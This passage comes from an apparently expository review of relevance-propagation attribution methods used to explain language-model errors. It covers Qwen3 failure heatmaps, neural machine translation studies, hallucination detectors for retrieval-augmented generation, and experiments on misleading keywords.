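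Apart from this comparison, Tan and colleagues used only AttnLRP. They inspected the heatmaps by hand and sorted the explainable failures into those in which a relevant word had too little weight, those in which an irrelevant word had too much, and those with both faults. Too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. On IFEval, when Qwen3-0.6B answered directly, 14 of 20 failures had only underweighted words and five had both faults. When it wrote out its reasoning first, 11 of 19 failures had only underweighted words and six had both faults.

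A programming task provides an example of a misleading word. The model had to write a function that returns the even digits between two numbers, *a* and *b*, given in either order. The loop therefore has to start from the smaller number, so "for num in range" should continue with "(min", but Qwen3-0.6B wrote "(a". AttnLRP gave a high positive score to the same characters in the function's first line, where they introduce its inputs, so the model may have copied them from there. These characters contributed much less in Qwen3-8B.

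The frequency of underweighted words is less informative than it seems. Tan and colleagues selected cases in which the error token had the higher logit, so the words that favoured the contrast token were too weak in every case. Annotators also had to judge how much weight a word should have had. Two annotators initially agreed on the pattern in only 39 per cent of 18 IFEval failures, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among three labels. They agreed in 47 to 71 per cent of cases on whether the heatmap explained the failure at all. After they discussed the definitions, agreement rose to 83 per cent on the pattern and 88 per cent on whether the heatmap explained the failure, but Tan and colleagues report these later figures only for programming failures. Another team with the same heatmaps might therefore count the patterns differently.

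Of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, 23 showed no clear cause in the heatmap. For these, Tan and colleagues traced how relevance moved between layers. One backward pass gives the relevance of every hidden state, but not how much of it came from each hidden state in an earlier layer. To find that out for position $j$ in a later layer $t$ and position $i$ in an earlier layer $s$, they compute

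$$A_{ji} = h_s^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial \big(h_t^{(j)} \cdot g_t^{(j)}\big)}{\partial h_s^{(i)}}$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, and $g_t^{(j)}$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the later hidden state. The gradient comes from AttnLRP's modified backward pass and is then held fixed. Computing it this way takes a separate backward pass for every position $j$. Processing several copies of the prompt at once, and tracing a different position in each, is faster. With 16 copies, the time for a 252-token prompt fell from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds.

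Tan and colleagues applied this to the failure in which Qwen3-0.6B wrote "First" instead of opening a bracket. The relevance of the bracket symbol rose from 6.7 to 14 at layer 16, where it collected relevance from the words around it and briefly overtook "First". After that, "First" made large contributions to the final position in layers 18, 20 and 23, while the bracket did so only in layers 22 and 24. The trace shows the layers where "First" won but doesn't explain why it won there. They also did not change these layers to test whether the bracket would then have won.

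Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained after this step. Tan and colleagues suspect that arithmetic errors arise in individual neurons, which their graphs don't show separately because they add up all the neurons at a position. In another MATH failure, nearly all the relevance came from the special token at the start of the text and very little from the preceding reasoning. They interpret this as a built-in bias of the model that overrode the reasoning. But the AttnLRP software's developers warn that its scores for Qwen3 are skewed towards the first token, so the pattern may come partly from the method.

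### The same errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B and divided the attribution between the instruction, the rest of the request and the words already written. The larger models corrected most of the failures. In the smallest model, the instruction did not count against the error on average. In the larger models, it had a clearly negative score, meaning that it pushed towards the right token. Where a larger model still preferred the wrong token, the scores were nearly the same as in the smallest model.

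Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But when a larger model prefers the contrast token, the logit difference is negative, and scores that divide up this difference tend to be negative too. The scores of the other two parts also fell, and a shift confined to the instruction would have been better evidence. In the one MATH failure for which the paper prints figures, the average relevance at the last position did not fall steadily with size. It was 0.69 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, −1.29 for 1.7 billion, 0.17 for 4 billion and −0.04 for 8 billion.

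The choice of cases also favours the larger models. Tan and colleagues picked prompts that the smallest model had failed on, and even another equally weak model would probably get some of these right. Their analysis of Olmo-3-7B-Think has the same bias. They followed failures from an early stage of training and found that the logit difference and the relevance both fell as training went on. To correct for this bias, they could have included prompts that the small or early model got right and the larger or later one got wrong. No model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

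### Errors in translation

Researchers used relevance propagation to study errors well before large language models existed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network to translate Chinese into English and compared relevance with attention on individual mistakes. In one sentence, a president "wins votes of confidence in senate and house", but the network's translation described winning over a "democratic vote of confidence in the senate". For the invented word "democratic", attention pointed to the Chinese word for "confidence", while relevance pointed more to the Chinese sentence's end token and the English words already written.

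This kind of network has attention weights only for the source sentence, so attention could not have highlighted the English words. In current language models, the same attention heads cover both the prompt and the words the model has already generated, so relevance propagation no longer has this advantage.

In another sentence, the network left out a negation. The original says that there will be no development to speak of, and the translation says "we will talk about development". When the network wrote "about", attention and relevance both gave their highest score to "bu", the Chinese word for "not". A user who saw either map might therefore conclude that the network had taken the negation into account. A contrastive explanation could have shown whether "bu" favoured a negative word over "about", but Ding and colleagues explained only the word the network wrote. They did not test either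 kind of explanation by removing words, so these cases show how the maps differ but not which is more faithful. *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a survey of the field, describes similar work with gradients, in which the importance of each source word hints at what the network failed to translate.

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) used LRP to measure how much each new word depends on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. They scaled the relevance so that the two shares add up to 1. When they gave an English–French transformer the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share dropped sharply at every position, even if the unrelated text was only one token long. This supports the common view that a translation model hallucinates when it relies too much on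 its own text and too little on the source. Minimum risk training, in which the model learns from its own translations, increased the source's share.

Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions when calculating these shares. This keeps every share between 0 and 1, but it hides words that counted against the output. They had tried including negative contributions but rejected the result because the heatmaps did not look reasonable, which is a judgement of plausibility. They caused the problem with unrelated text instead of collecting real mistranslations, and they did not repeat the measurement with attention or gradients.

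### Made-up details in answers from documents

A language model that answers from a document may fail in the same way, by ceasing to rely on the document. In *LRP4RAG*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether relevance can reveal such errors in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of texts and adds the best match to the prompt. They propagated the logit of every answer token back to the document. Their softmax rule is the same as AttnLRP's, but the rule they print for products lacks the factor of one half, so it would count a product's contribution twice, as gradient×input does.

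The first test used RAGTruth, a collection of answers by various language models in which human annotators had marked the made-up content. It covered the answers of two Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The source document had more relevance, on average, in sound answers than in hallucinated ones, but the difference was too small to detect hallucinations well. With the best threshold listed, average relevance classified 60 per cent of the smaller model's answers correctly and 59 per cent of the larger model's. Always choosing the more common label would have been right for 52 and 60 per cent respectively, so the relevance score did not help with the larger model.

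*LRP4RAG* therefore builds two more elaborate detectors. The first turns the relevance of the document's words into a list of about 200 numbers and trains a classifier on it. The second takes the fifth of the document's sentences with the highest average relevance and also asks a language model which sentences matter most for the answer. The language model then compares the two selections with each other and with the answer, and decides whether the answer is sound. Hu, He and colleagues tested both detectors on 2,000 answers by each of two Qwen2.5 models to prompts from Dolly-15k, a set of instructions with accompanying texts. GPT-4 had labelled the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications:

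| Detector | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance plus language model's checks | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| SEP (classifier on hidden states) | 73.1 | 71.1 |
| SAPLMA (classifier on hidden states) | 70.7 | 69.1 |
| Relevance alone, best of four classifiers | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Similarity of several answers | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer is) | 56.5 | 48.6 |

Relevance alone does clearly worse than the two classifiers on hidden states. For the smaller model, it is barely better than always guessing that the answer is sound, which would be right about 63 per cent of the time. On RAGTruth, the best relevance classifier scored 69 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model, against 62 per cent for a language model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. Hu, He and colleagues do not report the accuracy of SEP and SAPLMA on RAGTruth, and three other baselines each have the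 same figures for both Llama models, which makes the comparison hard to trust.

Much of the winning detector's accuracy comes from the language model's checks. When the researchers removed the comparison between the two selections of sentences, accuracy on the smaller model's answers fell from 77.2 to 73.8 per cent. Without the comparison between the high-relevance sentences and the answer, it fell to 71.5 per cent. Removing the only check that does not use relevance caused the largest drop, to 70.2 per cent. The researchers did not remove both relevance checks at once, so the total contribution of LRP is unclear.

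None of the ten baselines uses attention weights or gradients as attribution scores. Hu, He and colleagues reject attention because it is hard to tell what individual heads do or how much each one contributes, and they illustrate LRP's advantage with heatmaps of a picture. A fair comparison would keep the detectors the same and replace only the relevance scores, first with attention weights and then with gradient×input. Speed would matter too, because the backward pass took 0.131 seconds per token, about three times as long as generating the token. *RePPL* (2025) uses attention and attention rollout to explain hallucinations because gradients would be too slow for a detector that runs while people use the model.

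Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* that *LRP4RAG* introduces a lot of noise by adding up relevance scores for every word of the answer. Words that only connect one phrase to the next depend mostly on the text just before them, whether or not the content is true. They therefore apply AttnLRP only to words that carry meaning, such as nouns, verbs and negations, and use the scores to link each fragment of the answer to the fragments it depends on most. In their example, a hallucinated fragment depended more on the model's own earlier text and less on the document. The document may still have been important, since it may have shaped the earlier text. Overlooking this possibility would be Nguyen's self-attribution fallacy.

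A small language model then takes each fragment together with the fragments linked to it and classifies whether they agree. Hu, Li and colleagues report better overall results than earlier detectors, including *LRP4RAG*. But the small model had already been trained on a large amount of other data to classify whether two texts agree, so it could detect many contradictions from the wording alone. LRP mainly selects which passages the model receives. Attention or gradients could select them too, but Hu, Li and colleagues do not include a detector that works this way among their baselines.

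### Removing a misleading keyword

Removing words can also identify the cause of a real error without an attribution method. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) give an example similar to the Sydney case in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They asked a model which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no connection with an act called the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, who did have that connection. Both men recorded for Warner Bros., but the model may associate the label more strongly with Clapton.

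To measure such effects, Tong and colleagues replaced a keyword's embedding with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary and recorded how far the model's preference for the wrong answer changed. They tested 454 wrong and 612 right answers to questions about scientists. The average size of the change was 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones, so a very influential word is not in itself a sign of an error. Pairs of keywords changed this preference in opposite directions more often in wrong answers (19.3 per cent) than in right ones (13.7 per cent), a conflict that only scores with a sign can show.

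Tong and colleagues also tested where the associations come from. They trained three models further on facts about invented people and varied how often one of two competing facts appeared. The more often a fact appeared in training, the more the model later favoured the person connected with it. Kang and Choi had found only a correlation between wrong answers and names that often occur together, whereas this experiment changed the frequency directly. The result supports the idea that a model could answer "Sydney" because the name appears so often with "Australia" in its training data.

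They then used removal to detect errors, taking out the most influential keyword and letting the model answer again. The model often moved to the right answer if its first answer was wrong, but tended to become undecided if it was right. On questions where the model had shown knowledge of the relevant facts, this method separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.91. Unlike Tan and colleagues, they looked at what replaced the wrong answer, although with only two candidates, a shift away from one is largely a shift towards the other.
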